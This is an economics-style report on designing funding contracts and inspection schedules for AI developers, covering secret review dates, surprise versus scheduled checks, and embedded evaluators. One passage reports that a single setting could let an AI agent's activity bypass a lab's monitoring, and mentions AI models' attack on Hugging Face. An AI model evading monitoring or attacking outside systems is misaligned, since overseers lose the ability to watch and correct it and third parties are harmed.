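### Why a fixed cut-off draws false claims

A single final deadline works badly for a two-stage project because a team still in the first stage near the end has almost no reason to continue, and so diverts the money. With one month left, its chance of finishing both stages is about 0.3 per cent, while diverting that month's money is worth $830,000. The reward for finishing would have to exceed $250 million to make working the better choice, but the project is worth only $100 million. Green and Taylor describe such a team as one that "runs out of steam".

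One remedy is to stop teams that lack the milestone at an earlier date, which works well if the investor can see the milestone for itself. The best contract then stops these teams at year 2.28 and gives a team that reaches the milestone on the last day one more year to finish. The investor expects to gain $24.2 million from this contract.

The same contract fails once the investor has to rely on the developer's claims. On the day before the cut-off, a developer that hasn't reached the milestone gets nothing by admitting it. If it claims to have reached the milestone, it gets another year of funding to divert, worth $10 million, so every developer makes the claim and passes the review.

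The investor can try to get honest reports by paying a developer that admits failure as much as it could gain by lying. This is cheaper than letting the developer lie, because a month of diversion costs the investor the whole month's funding and gives the developer only half as much. But a team with a real breakthrough needs a long second stage to finish, and the more time the contract allows, the more a developer can gain by lying and the larger the payment must be. The best contract of this kind is a poor compromise. The investor waits until year 2.83, pays $2.9 million to a developer that admits failure, and gives any other developer only three and a half months for the second stage. The investor's expected gain is $15.3 million.

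### The investor's secret cut-off

Green and Taylor's best contract has a soft deadline, before which the investor guarantees funding without asking about progress. In the example, this deadline falls at 1.40 years. If the developer completes the project before then, it collects a reward that depends only on the completion date, for instance $39.5 million if it finishes at one year.

At the soft deadline, the investor asks whether the developer has reached its milestone. If the developer says yes, it gets a hard deadline 1.56 years later; otherwise it goes on probation. During probation the investor keeps paying but may stop at any moment, with the same probability every day. If the developer reports the milestone during probation, the risk of a sudden stop ends and it gets the same 1.56 years to finish. The reward for completion is $42.0 million immediately after a report and falls to $16.4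 million at the hard deadline.

The terms depend on u_s, the value of the contract to a developer on probation. It solves

(λu_s/φ + 2) e^(−λu_s/φ) = (λΠ − 2c)/(λΠ − c),

which gives $15.6 million here. The hard deadline allows u_s/φ years, or 1.56. The rate at which the investor stops projects on probation is

σ = φ/u_s,

or 0.64 a year, which is about 5 per cent a month. The soft deadline is (u* − u_s)/φ, where u* is the developer's expected gain at signing under the investor's best contract, in this case $29.5 million.

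Green and Taylor point out that instead of running a lottery every day, the investor can secretly draw a single date on which probation will end. To match the constant rate, it would draw the delay after the soft deadline from an exponential distribution with an average of 1.56 years. Unlike in a surprise inspection, nobody checks anything when the date arrives, and the funding stops.

The developer gains nothing by lying, because the average length of probation equals the time allowed by the hard deadline. A developer without the milestone could claim to have reached it and divert money for 1.56 years, which is worth $15.6 million. Telling the truth and diverting money until the investor stops funding is also worth $15.6 million on average. Working is just as attractive as diverting, because reaching the milestone raises the value of the developer's contract by $10 million and a working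 team reaches it at a rate of one a year. A developer that has reached the milestone strictly prefers to say so, because it expects to finish soon and does not want to risk probation.

This works only if the cut-off date is secret, because a developer that learned its cut-off was 1 June would claim the milestone on 31 May. It also matters how the date is drawn. If the investor drew it evenly from the twelve months after the soft deadline, a developer still on probation in the last of those months would know that it had at most a few weeks left, and a false claim would gain it 1.56 years. Under the exponential draw, a developer that has survived a year of probation faces the same odds as on the first day, so it never becomes worthwhile to start lying.

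The lottery also gives a team a better chance of success than a certain stop with the same average time. A team that needs two breakthroughs has a 9.0 per cent chance of making both in six months and a 26.4 per cent chance in a year. If a coin toss decides whether the team gets a year or no time at all, its chance is 13.2 per cent, although the average time is still six months. Green and Taylor describe the random stop as a way to "pause the clock", because teams that survive it keep all of their short remaining time instead of having it run down.

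Senkov's argument for a fixed date depends on the opposite curvature, which arises because a team that passes his review keeps all the time up to the final date. When progress reports can't be verified, the investor can't offer a long time to finish without tempting teams to claim progress they haven't made, and a small amount of time is nearly useless to a team that still needs both breakthroughs.

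About a quarter of teams reach the soft deadline without their milestone. The lottery stops 39 per cent of these teams, or a tenth of all projects, before they reach the milestone. Another tenth reach the milestone but miss the hard deadline, and the remaining 80 per cent succeed.

| What the investor and developer know | Best contract | Investor's expected gain | Developer's expected gain | Chance of completion |
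|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the milestone | Announced cut-off in year 2.28 | $24.2 million | $22.8 million | 81% |
| Only the developer sees it | Soft deadline in year 1.40, then the investor's secret cut-off | $16.3 million | $29.5 million | 80% |
| Only the developer sees it, and the contract allows no lottery | Announced cut-off in year 2.83, with a payment for admitting failure | $15.3 million | $31.2 million | 82% |
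| Neither sees it | One final deadline in year 3.14 | $15.1 million | $31.4 million | 82% |

In this case, a secret review date is worth about $1 million more to the investor than an announced one, while being able to see whether the milestone has been reached is worth almost $8 million. An investor with limited patience for negotiation should ask for evidence of progress first and a secret date second.

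### Binding the investor to the draw

When the secret date arrives, the investor has to stop funding a team that is working honestly on a worthwhile project. Letting probation continue would gain the investor $10.7 million on average, so it will be tempted to ignore the date. The developer may not be able to tell, because it has never seen the date. A developer that expects this has little to fear from probation. The investor could deposit the date in a sealed envelope with a third party, who would open it on the day, but even then both sides could agree to cancel the contract and continue.

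This is probably why such clauses are hard to find. Green and Taylor know of no funder that specifies a random deadline. They point to vague threats, such as a warning from the US National Institutes of Health that researchers whose progress reports are extremely late "risk losing funding". They argue, fairly, that such policies are closer to soft deadlines than hard ones. But a vague threat leaves the investor free to decide what to do when a report is late, and it will usually prefer to keep paying. Grant recipients who have seen others file late without consequences will expect the same.

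Green and Taylor show that bargaining power changes only the soft deadline, while the hard deadline and the probation are the same in every efficient division of the gains. If the developer could dictate terms that left the investor just willing to sign, the soft deadline in the example would move from year 1.40 to year 4.30.

### Paperwork, harder milestones and hidden results

Green and Taylor (2016) prove in their *Online Appendix for Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* that a small reporting cost helps the investor, even though the cost is the same for true and false reports and the investor gets nothing from the effort itself. Suppose a developer that has claimed its milestone can get five more weeks by filing a formal report that takes $1 million worth of effort. A developer that lied could divert only $1 million in those weeks, so it would gain nothing by filing.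 One that really reached the milestone may well finish in that time. The investor can therefore offer honest developers extra weeks without making lies more profitable, and many developers finish early and never file the report. With the other terms adjusted to match, the investor's expected gain rises from $16.3 million to $17.0 million. If the report takes too much effort, though, the investor loses more by compensating honest developers than it gains.

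The investor also benefits if the first stage is somewhat harder than the second. The best contract already gives the team more time on average for the first stage, so it suits a project whose early work takes longer. If the first stage takes 1.2 years on average and the second 0.8, the investor expects to gain $16.9 million. Parties who can choose their milestone should therefore put it a little past the halfway point. Putting it very early or very late makes the project nearly the same as one with a single stage, and the advantage disappears.

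An investor could also have an outside laboratory run the milestone test and seal the result, so that the developer wouldn't know it and couldn't lie about it, but the investor would end up with less than if it asked a developer that knew the result and had reason to lie. A developer that doesn't know whether it has passed is easier to keep working, because it may be closer to finishing than it thinks. But the investor then has to treat all developers alike, and a random stop would hit those that had passed as often as those that hadn't. Its best option is a single deadline, which leaves it with $15.1 million. Green and Taylor advise making good use of what the developer knows instead of trying to suppress it.

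### When the developer hides good news

*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) studies a developer that says too little, rather than one that claims too much, which has been the danger so far. Nobody knows at the start whether the project is good. A good project is more likely to succeed, and success is public. Before succeeding, the developer may privately find proof that the project is good, such as a promising test result. The work takes effort, and the investor pays the developer bonuses for success.

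In Li's example, each period of work costs the developer 1 unit, and the project has a 75 per cent chance of being good. In each period, a good project has a 50 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of producing a finding. A poor project has a 10 per cent chance of success and never produces a finding.

If both sides could see findings, the investor would offer a bonus of 3.68 for success in the first three periods and cut it to 2 as soon as a finding arrived. A bonus of 2 is enough for a developer that knows the project is good, because half of it covers the cost of the work. But when only the developer sees the finding, it has no reason to report it. If it stays quiet, it can expect to earn 3.68/2 − 1, or 0.84, in each remaining period with the higher bonus, compared with nothing if it reports the finding.

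Under Li's best contract, the bonus for success does not depend on the developer's reports. It is 3.57 in the first period, 3.61 in the second, 3.68 in the third and 2 in every later period. After the third period, a developer with a finding continues, while one without a finding quits because a bonus of 2 no longer justifies the effort. The investor therefore learns whether the developer has a finding without needing a report. Li proves that the investor could not do better by using wages, severance payments or bonuses that depended on reports.

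The bonus for success rises over the three periods. A developer who makes a finding in the first period has two more well-paid periods in which to profit from it. This prospect already encourages work, so the investor can offer a smaller bonus. In the third period, there are no later periods to provide that encouragement, so the bonus must be larger.

Li also shows that proof alone is not enough to produce timely reports. Even if every finding comes with a laboratory record that nobody can fake, the best contract stays the same, because the developer can still withhold the record. This result doesn't carry over to the diversion example, where a developer gains nothing by withholding a milestone it can prove, since every month of delay leaves it one month less to finish. In that example, proof would let the investor use the announced cut-off in year 2.28 and gain almost $8 million.

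The drafter needs to know whether the contract gives the developer a reason to falsely claim a milestone or to hide one. A developer who gets more money or time for reporting a milestone may claim one falsely, so requiring evidence helps. If reporting a milestone leads to worse terms, such as a smaller reward because the remaining work now looks easy, the developer may not report it. In that case, the drafter should not tie pay to the report.

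In Li's contract, the developer bears the cost of the work, so a low bonus is enough to make a pessimistic developer quit. This seriously limits the contract's use for staged funding. An investor that pays $20 million a year for computing can't count on a low bonus to end the project, because a developer that can divert the money will keep accepting it. Li notes that in Green and Taylor's model, stopping a project punishes the developer by ending the private benefit from diversion, which is why random stops are useful. For an AI developer, the bonus schedule is a better guide to how to reward success than to when to stop funding the work. Li sees the same separation between payment amounts and stopping decisions at the NIH, which uses annual reports to decide whether a grant continues but generally sets the yearly amounts in advance.

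### Setbacks and failing projects

Developers also report bad news, and some of it is false. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) models a contractor that hides idle time by inventing setbacks or reporting real ones late. Only the contractor sees the setbacks, each of which sends the team back to the beginning. The project is complete after a certain period of work without a setback.

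The sponsor gives the contractor a time budget and pays a fixed reward for completion plus a bonus for time left over. Early setbacks have no consequences beyond the time they use up. If the contractor reports a setback when too little time remains to start again, the sponsor decides at random whether to extend the budget or cancel the project. Suppose the work takes twelve months without interruption and the contractor reports a setback with three months left. The sponsor extends the remaining time to twelve months with a probability of 25 per cent and otherwise cancels the project. The contractor gains nothing by inventing a setback, because it has three months left on average whether or not it reports one. The sponsor avoids paying for three months of work that could not finish the project.

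A project can receive many extensions in a row, run far over budget and still end in cancellation. Feng and colleagues argue that such disasters result partly from good contracts and not always from incompetence. This is hard to test, since a badly run project would look much the same from outside. Their treatment of commitment is more useful to a drafter. A sponsor that isn't bound by the lottery would rather extend than cancel, so its best response is to allow more time at the start. This makes the project less likely to reach the point where the sponsor would have to cancel it.

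*Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) considers a firm that relies on an expert to say when a project has turned bad and should stop, even though the expert will then lose their job. The best contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as the deadline approaches, so an expert who delays the bad news loses money. An earlier version, *Optimal project termination with an informed agent* (Madsen, 2016), calls the payment a golden parachute. If the firm can also learn from the project's output, the deadline starts out hard and becomes softer as performance declines. In a funding contract, the equivalent would be a wind-down payment, largest in the first months, for a developer that admits the approach has failed.

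### What separates the secret date from the announced one

Green and Taylor's investor has a reason to set a deadline because the developer can secretly divert funding. Without that possibility, the developer would gain nothing from a false claim. Their investor stops projects it would rather continue. In Senkov's model, the developer can't slow the work down, and the investor stops only projects that have become bad investments.

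The review date is secret rather than fixed because the investor cannot verify the developer's claims. If the developer could prove it had reached the milestone, the investor in the diversion example would announce its cut-off, as Senkov's developer does. Without proof, Senkov's announced date would fail too. A developer that had not reached its milestone by year 1.95 of the $47 million project could claim that it had and receive up to $49 million more, so the investor would refuse to fund the project.

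A secret date would help that project only if the investor also paid for success. Otherwise, developers with and without the milestone would both choose whatever terms promised the longest funding, and the investor would learn nothing from their choices. In Green and Taylor's contract, the large reward for completion makes a developer with the milestone prefer a fixed 1.56 years to a probation of uncertain length with the same average. A drafter who copies the secret cut-off but leaves out the reward will penalize honest developers and liars alike at random.

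Who writes the terms affects the date more than it affects the lottery. Senkov's investor would set an earlier review date, while Green and Taylor's developer would keep the probation but set a later soft deadline. Only the investor can choose the cut-off date privately, though, because a developer that knew the date would know exactly when to make its false claim.

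## When the investor can inspect: scheduled and surprise checks

An investor who can't trust a developer's reports may be able to send an inspector to go through the spending records, question the staff or run a test on the developer's own machines. Each visit costs money and interrupts the work, so the investor has to choose how often to inspect. The investor also has to choose whether to announce the dates. A surprise inspection is less harsh on an honest team than Green and Taylor's secret cut-off, because the team keeps its funding if it passes.

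Inspecting helps only if the investor acts on what it finds, which Bergemann and Hege's watchful investor failed to do. In the next model, the investor has bound itself to end the project if the developer fails an inspection.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

Ball and Knoepfle found in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (2023) that the best timing depends on what the developer's work is for. If the work mainly produces breakthroughs, inspections at equal, announced intervals are cheapest. If it mainly prevents breakdowns, such as an accident at a nuclear plant or a default at a bank, the investor should inspect at random times.

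In this model, the developer works or shirks at each moment, and the investor can't see which. Working brings a breakthrough at rate λG, and shirking brings a breakdown at rate λB. Everyone sees either event, and either one ends the project. Suppose for now that an inspection reveals any shirking since the project began. The investor looks for the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the developer working all the time.

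Take a developer that makes a breakthrough at an average rate of one a year if it works, and earns $8 million when it does. It could instead divert $10 million a year, and then the project would simply drag on. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, honest work is worth $7.3 million to the developer at the start. The investor can safely wait until the developer could have diverted that much, which takes nine months, so it announces an inspection every nine months. In general, if shirking pays at least as much per year as working, the interval τ solves

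1 − e^(−(λB + r)τ) = U1/U0,

where r is the discount rate, U1 is the value of honest work to the developer and U0 is what it would gain by shirking for ever if nobody inspected.

The investor could instead inspect at random, with the same chance every day. It would then need an inspection every nine and a half months on average, slightly less often than with scheduled inspections. But if each inspection costs $1 million, the expected cost over the life of the project rises from about $770,000 to $1.16 million in today's money.

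Random dates cost more because the investor pays for an inspection only if the project is still running when the date arrives. More than half of honest developers make their breakthrough within the first nine months, so the investor never has to inspect them. Random dates bring some inspections much earlier, before most honest developers have finished, and sometimes two in quick succession. The late inspections don't save enough to offset this. A developer that diverts the money never makes a breakthrough, so it knows it will still be there at the inspection. It loses almost as much from an inspection in month twelve as from one in month six, so spreading the dates does little to deter it.

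The argument reverses when the developer's job is to prevent breakdowns, because neglect shortens the project. A developer that neglects security expects a disaster to end the project soon, so it worries much more about an inspection tomorrow than one next year. An honest developer keeps the project alive, so the investor pays for most of the inspections it schedules, whether early or late. Early inspections therefore deter a lot of neglect relative to their cost, and under a random schedule an inspection could always come soon.

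In one of Ball and Knoepfle's examples, discounting and the risk that the project ends together reduce the value of the future at a rate of 1 a year if the developer works and 2 a year if it shirks. Under their formulas, the investor must then inspect either every six months on a fixed schedule or every ten months on average at random times, and the random schedule costs 24 per cent less. With other numbers, the gain from choosing the better schedule can be arbitrarily large, whether that schedule is fixed or random. If shirking doesn't change the expected length of the project, the two schedules cost the same.

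The best random schedule keeps the chance of an inspection the same every day, just as Green and Taylor's investor keeps the risk of a stop constant during probation. If the investor instead tried to exploit the developer's short horizon further by inspecting either almost immediately or very late, a developer that had escaped the early inspection would know it was safe for a long time and would stop working.

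Surprise inspections also become more attractive if the developer discounts the future more heavily than the investor, because it then behaves more like someone expecting a disaster. But in the example with breakthroughs once a year, the developer's discount rate would have to exceed 110 per cent a year before random inspections became cheaper. A start-up about to run out of cash might be that impatient, but a company with billions in the bank is not.

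Under the best schedule, every developer works and passes every inspection. The investor will therefore be tempted to skip inspections, because it expects to find no problems, so it must commit to carrying them out. Ball and Knoepfle point out that it needs to commit only to the next date, rather than to a timetable for a whole three-year project, because it would choose the same schedule again after each pass.

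Breakthroughs are public in this model, so an inspection checks only whether the developer has been working. If only the developer knows whether it has reached its milestone, the investor still needs proof or a contract like Green and Taylor's.

### Inspections that miss things

Real inspectors miss a lot, so Ball and Knoepfle assume that evidence of shirking appears only after a delay, at an average rate of δ a year. A developer that has shirked for t years passes an inspection with probability e^(−δt). A second inspection soon after the first is nearly useless, because even a developer that began shirking in between has probably left nothing to find. This gives the investor a reason to space inspections out.

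Equal intervals remain best for breakthrough projects because they already space the checks well. For projects that aim to prevent breakdowns, the best timing depends on the quality of the test. The table applies Ball and Knoepfle's results to the same example.

| Average time before neglect leaves evidence | Cheapest schedule |
|---|---|
| None | The same chance of an inspection every day, with ten months between inspections on average |
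| 2.4 months | No inspection for 4.3 months, a 68 per cent chance of one on the day that period ends, and a constant daily chance after that |
| Between about 3 and 10 months | Fixed dates |
| More than 10 months | No schedule keeps the developer working |

Even in the second row, surprise checks save only about 2 per cent compared with the best fixed schedule. An investor with a weak test therefore gains little by hiding the date and would do better to improve the test.

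All this assumes that the developer can't remove evidence of neglect. Suppose it can, by working hard for a while, so that the evidence disappears at a rate ρ once the developer goes back to work. For example, a company might leave its security alerts unread for months and clear the backlog in the week before a scheduled review, and an inspector who looked only at the queue would find it empty. If the evidence disappears quickly enough (ρ + λG ≥ δ + λB), the best schedule is again random, with the same chance of inspection each day. This holds even when the developer's job is to produce breakthroughs.

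The drafter should ask how quickly the developer could fix whatever the inspector will check. If two weeks is enough, announcing the date is dangerous.

### Inspecting to learn

So far the investor has inspected only to keep the developer working, but investors also inspect to decide whether to keep paying. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies an inspector with both aims. In its model, a firm's quality switches randomly between high and low, and effort makes high quality more likely. The public judges the firm by the result of its latest inspection and how long ago it took place, so the firm works to protect its reputation.

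Information from an inspection becomes outdated gradually. Suppose that a hard-working firm slips from high to low quality at a rate of 0.2 a year and recovers at a rate of 0.8. If an inspector finds its quality high, the chance that its quality is low is 1.6 per cent a month later, 13 per cent after a year and never more than 20 per cent. An inspector who wants information should therefore wait until the firm's quality has had time to change. Random dates waste some visits on firms that were inspected very recently.

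Varas and colleagues find that fixed, periodic reviews are best when the inspector mainly wants information, and that random inspections, equally likely at any time, are best when it mainly wants effort. When it wants both, firms get a "holiday" without inspections after each visit. When the holiday ends, the inspector visits some firms immediately, and the rest face the same chance of a visit each day from then on. Ball and Knoepfle derive the same schedule for moderately good tests, but the holiday in their model results from the weakness of the test rather than the freshness of the last result.

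US regulators require some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, while restaurant hygiene inspectors usually turn up unannounced. Advance notice matters more in restaurants because a cook who knows the date can clean the kitchen the night before, whereas a worn aircraft part will still be there on the day of the check.

Varas and colleagues expect direct financial incentives to strengthen the case for fixed dates, because a firm with money at stake needs less pressure from surprise checks. Staged funding fits this situation fairly well. An investor deciding whether to release a $10 billion tranche mainly wants to know how the project is going, and a developer that earns a large reward for success already has a reason to work.

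### When the next tranche is the reward

A review can also motivate people by affecting what position they hold later. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asks why an employer would review someone halfway if it will see the final results anyway. With no limit on pay, it wouldn't need to, since a large enough bonus at the end would be enough motivation. Many employers can't pay such a bonus, but they can reward good early work with a better position later, and a review lets them decide who gets it.

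The best review sorts workers into at most four groups. The employer dismisses the worst without pay, keeps the next group on under a demanding target, and gives better performers an easier target. If money is very tight, the employer also pays the few top performers the maximum at once and releases them from further work. This review can get full effort from workers when a capped bonus at the end could not.

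A later review rests on better evidence but leaves less future work to serve as the reward, and a promise of another year's position is worth much more than a promise of another week's. Suppose that a year of honest work raises measured output by one standard deviation of a year's random variation. An honest worker's chance of beating the average idle worker is then 61 per cent after one month and 84 per cent after a year, compared with 50 per cent for an idle worker. Cetemen and colleagues prove that a review very close to the start leaves the employer worse off than no review, because the employer would have to base large rewards on what is mostly noise. They also find that choosing the review date at random can help, because it eases the conflict between evidence and reward.

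A review near the end leaves an investor little to offer or withhold. Senkov's developer prefers a late date because it extends the funding, and here a late date also weakens the developer's reason to work in the meantime. The fourth group is harder to apply to developers. Release from further work rewards an employee who finds the work tiring, but a developer that wants more computing time would see it as a loss.

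### Nursing homes and fish markets

Inspectors of American nursing homes arrive unannounced, but the homes can guess roughly when they will come. The rules require a visit at least every 15 months and about once a year on average, and 74 per cent of visits come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) uses daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 and data on patients' care to measure how hard the homes worked in each week between inspections.

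Effort stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected its faults. It then drops and stays low until about week 35, when the risk of a new inspection starts to rise and effort rises with it. Patients' survival rises and falls in the same pattern. The researchers found no sign that homes admitted healthier patients at some points in the cycle than at others, so the change in care is the most likely cause of the change in survival.

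They then built a model of a home's choices, fitted it to these data and simulated other schedules with the same number of inspections. The table shows lives saved compared with no inspections. Its last column measures how much the regulator knows about a home's current quality in an average week, where 100 per cent is complete knowledge.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved a year | Regulator's information |
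|---|---|---|
| A fixed week that the homes know | 771 | 56.3% |
| The present, partly predictable timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| The same chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |

Making inspections fully unpredictable would save about as many extra lives as carrying out 10 per cent more of them. Some information would be lost, because some homes would go a long time without a visit. Varas and colleagues describe the same trade-off, though the loss here is small. No regulator has tried the change, so the gain is a model estimate, but the rise and fall of effort used in the model comes directly from the records.

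An experiment in Chile varied the schedule of inspections. The government bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while the fish breeds, and in 2015 it sent inspectors to street markets to fine vendors who broke the ban. The fine was $200, about two weeks' earnings, and the vendor also lost the fish. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the fisheries agency to randomly assign 106 groups of vendors to different treatments. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekdays at the same hour, and 44 groups on days that changed from week to week. The researchers then sent shoppers to the stalls to try to buy hake.

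Unpredictable visits cut the share of stalls with hake for sale by 19.2 percentage points compared with markets that got no visits. Predictable visits cut it by 6.0 points, too little to tell apart from no effect. If the schedule made no difference, a gap this wide between the two kinds of visit would appear by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. Each group of vendors moves between several markets during the week, so vendors who had worked out the inspectors' routine could sell where and when no visit was due.

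Vendors also learned to pass inspections. Some hid the hake in a cooler and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh fish on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, and inspectors were less likely to fine them. Across all the inspected markets without a public information campaign, enforcement reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 17.8 percentage points, but sales of hake in any form by only 13.0. An investor who measures success by what its inspectors find could similarly overestimate the effect of its inspections.

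Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also report that less frequent visits worked better, and suggest that frequent ones taught vendors the loopholes faster. Infrequent visits cut sales by 16.2 points and frequent ones by 7.0, but this evidence is much weaker because a difference of that size could easily be chance. The unpredictable schedule also required the agency to keep inspectors on call for longer.

Like nursing homes and fish vendors, AI developers know what they are doing between inspections, can learn the inspection routine, and can save their best behaviour for the inspector. Both field studies suggest that many would do so.

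But nursing homes and fish vendors can also improve their appearance quickly. In the nursing-home model, staffing and care in the latest week carry three quarters of the weight in how a home performs at inspection, and a vendor can hide a fish in seconds. In the week before a review, a research team can move computing time back to the project the investor is paying for, tidy its records or tune a model to a test it knows is coming, but it can't produce a missing breakthrough. The field evidence therefore supports surprise checks on spending, computing use and security more than a surprise date for judging a milestone.

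The penalties differ too. A Chilean inspector loses nothing by fining a vendor, whereas an investor that stops funding a developer may destroy the value of its own shares. Surprise inspections won't deter a developer that expects the investor to overlook whatever the inspector finds. Investors also have far less experience to learn from, since only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, while American regulators carry out about 15,000 nursing-home inspections a year.

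### Who could inspect an AI developer, and when

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models through the same kind of remote connection that customers use. These tests show what a model can do, but not how the company monitors it or uses its computing time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting independent evaluators inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. It focuses on safety, especially the risks from AI systems that companies use internally, not investment returns. But an investor's inspector would need much the same access and would face the same choice of dates.

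Such visits have begun. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how well the company monitors its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. Using AI to analyse the records cost about $400,000. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators.

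Charnock and colleagues consider four ways to time a visit.

| Timing | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, when the developer agrees to it | Easy to arrange, and useful for trying out new kinds of review | Long gaps, and the developer may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result |
| Periodic, for example every three months | Easy to plan, results are comparable over time, and evaluators can check whether the developer has fixed earlier faults | The developer can prepare its documents and staff, and the date may miss the moment that matters |
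| Event-based, for example after a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities | Uses scarce evaluators when the risk has changed, with a scope that suits the event | Triggers are hard to define, the developer has to report them, and some come only after harm |
| Unannounced, within an agreed period | Evaluators see ordinary conditions, and the developer has a reason to keep up good practice all the time | Vetting, equipment and staff at short notice, possible interruptions to training, and developers may refuse |

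An ad hoc review has the same weakness as discretionary reporting, even when the evaluators are thorough. METR's visit to Anthropic was ad hoc, which is reasonable for a first attempt but would be a poor basis for releasing a tranche.

Event-based reviews are less objective than they look, because most of the events happen inside the company and the developer decides in practice whether to trigger a review. It might sincerely believe that a new model is only a modest improvement, not the large jump that would bring in the evaluators.

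Surprise inspections are routine in nuclear safeguards and in food and drug manufacturing. Charnock and colleagues doubt that they add much when the developer would struggle to change the thing under review before a scheduled visit. Ball and Knoepfle's model supports this view, because in it the case for surprise is strongest when a developer can quickly fix what it has neglected.

Homewood and colleagues are more cautious in their 2025 proposal for outside reviews of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. They consider ad hoc, regular and event-based reviews but not unannounced ones. They leave the timing open in the least demanding version of their proposal and call for a review every 12 months in the two fuller versions. They expect companies to follow their frameworks more closely if a review is coming, and note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they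 have kept from their managers. But employees may also withhold information, and reviewers can leak what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020.

Twelve months between inspections now seems too long for much of what an inspector would check. Companies change their monitoring and internal models continually, so the results of a visit may be out of date within weeks. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer evaluators who stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events, only until permanent evaluators are available. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. The main danger is that residents grow too friendly with their hosts, and the proposed remedies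 are to rotate them or have colleagues outside the company review their findings.

An investor could not rely on these evaluators alone. Under the proposal, a developer may remove commercially sensitive details from the public report, and those may be the details the investor wants. Evaluators' pay should also not depend on their findings, so an investor could not offer them a bonus for finding fault with the developer. The investor would have to negotiate its own right to the relevant findings before signing.

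Even if evaluators have permanent access and watch the work every day, the investor still needs a review date, because it has to decide on a particular day whether to pay the next tranche. Permanent access does make surprise checks easier. Most of the work of an unannounced visit is vetting people, issuing equipment and arranging supervision, and this is already done for a resident evaluator. She can pick a morning at random and ask to see that day's computing logs.

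## Which results hold for frontier AI developers

Senkov's case for an announced review date assumes one investor, steady funding, two known stages and a developer that keeps to its contract. Deals with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, differ on nearly every point. Some differences strengthen the case for an announced date, while others remove the reason to hold a review at all.

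### Whether a contract can enforce the report

Senkov argues that a signed contract fixes when the developer reports, and that the legal consequences of inventing evidence keep its reports truthful. The first part is realistic. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts for 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. Almost 73 per cent made some right or payment depend on a later event. Excluding terms about founders staying with the company, about 55 per cent of these conditions had a time limit, usually 12 to 18 months after signing. The US National Venture Capital Association also added terms for tranches to its model share-purchase agreement in October 2025, according to Farrell Fritz's *Milestone Money NVCA Standardizes Tranched Financings*.

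Enforcement strengthens the case for an announced date, because a court can easily check whether a report arrived by, say, 1 March. A developer that had drawn its date in secret would have to prove that it hadn't drawn an earlier, less convenient one.

Honest content is harder to enforce, because a developer can improve a result without inventing anything. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, show that when an investor can abandon a project, the founder has a reason to make its short-term results look better than they are. They call this window dressing. An earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), found that a founder funded by a plain mix of debt and shares will always do it.

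Suppose an AI company sells $3 billion of services a month, a run rate of $36 billion a year, and will receive a tranche if its run rate reaches $40 billion on 1 March. In February it offers discounts that bring forward $400 million of March's orders. The run rate rises to $40.8 billion, the investor pays, and in March the run rate drops to $31.2 billion. A secret date would make this harder, since the company can't bring orders forward every month. But the investor could keep the announced date and count sales over twelve months instead, which the discounts would raise by only about 1 per cent. Window dressing therefore weakens the case for an announced date only where the parties can't find a measure that is hard to inflate this way.

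Cornelli and Yosha propose to discourage window dressing with a security that the investor can convert into shares. Window dressing then makes the investor less likely to abandon the project but more likely to convert, which leaves the founder with less of the profit. Kaplan and Stromberg found convertible preferred stock, a security of this kind, in 204 of their 213 financing rounds. Convertible securities probably do little to discourage window dressing at a company whose valuation has doubled in a few months, because its investors will expect to convert whatever the next result is.

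### Whether investors really stop

A review saves money only if the investor is willing to stop funding the project. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examines a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked more often on companies in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending, where outsiders find it hardest to judge progress. This supports the idea that investors use staging to learn about a project, but it doesn't show that they act well on what they learn.

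Later studies suggest that many investors don't stop funding a company when its prospects worsen. Guler's *Throwing good money after bad?* (2007) examined American venture investments from 1989 to 2004. Investors became less likely to end an investment the more rounds they had joined, even though expected returns fell from round to round. Guler points to politics inside the investing firms and pressure from co-investors and the firms' own backers.

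Distance from a failing company seems to help investors stop funding it. *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* (Devigne, Manigart and Wright) followed 1,060 venture investors through 1,618 funding rounds in 684 European technology companies. Domestic investors tended to keep funding failing companies, while foreign investors stopped more readily, even when they worked through a local office. The paper suggests that foreign investors are less attached to the founders and that committees with members abroad restrain the local staff. However, the study didn't observe the committees' decisions directly, and foreign investors may differ in other ways. Still, an investor in an AI developer could easily create similar distance by leaving funding decisions to people who neither negotiated the deal nor work with the developer.

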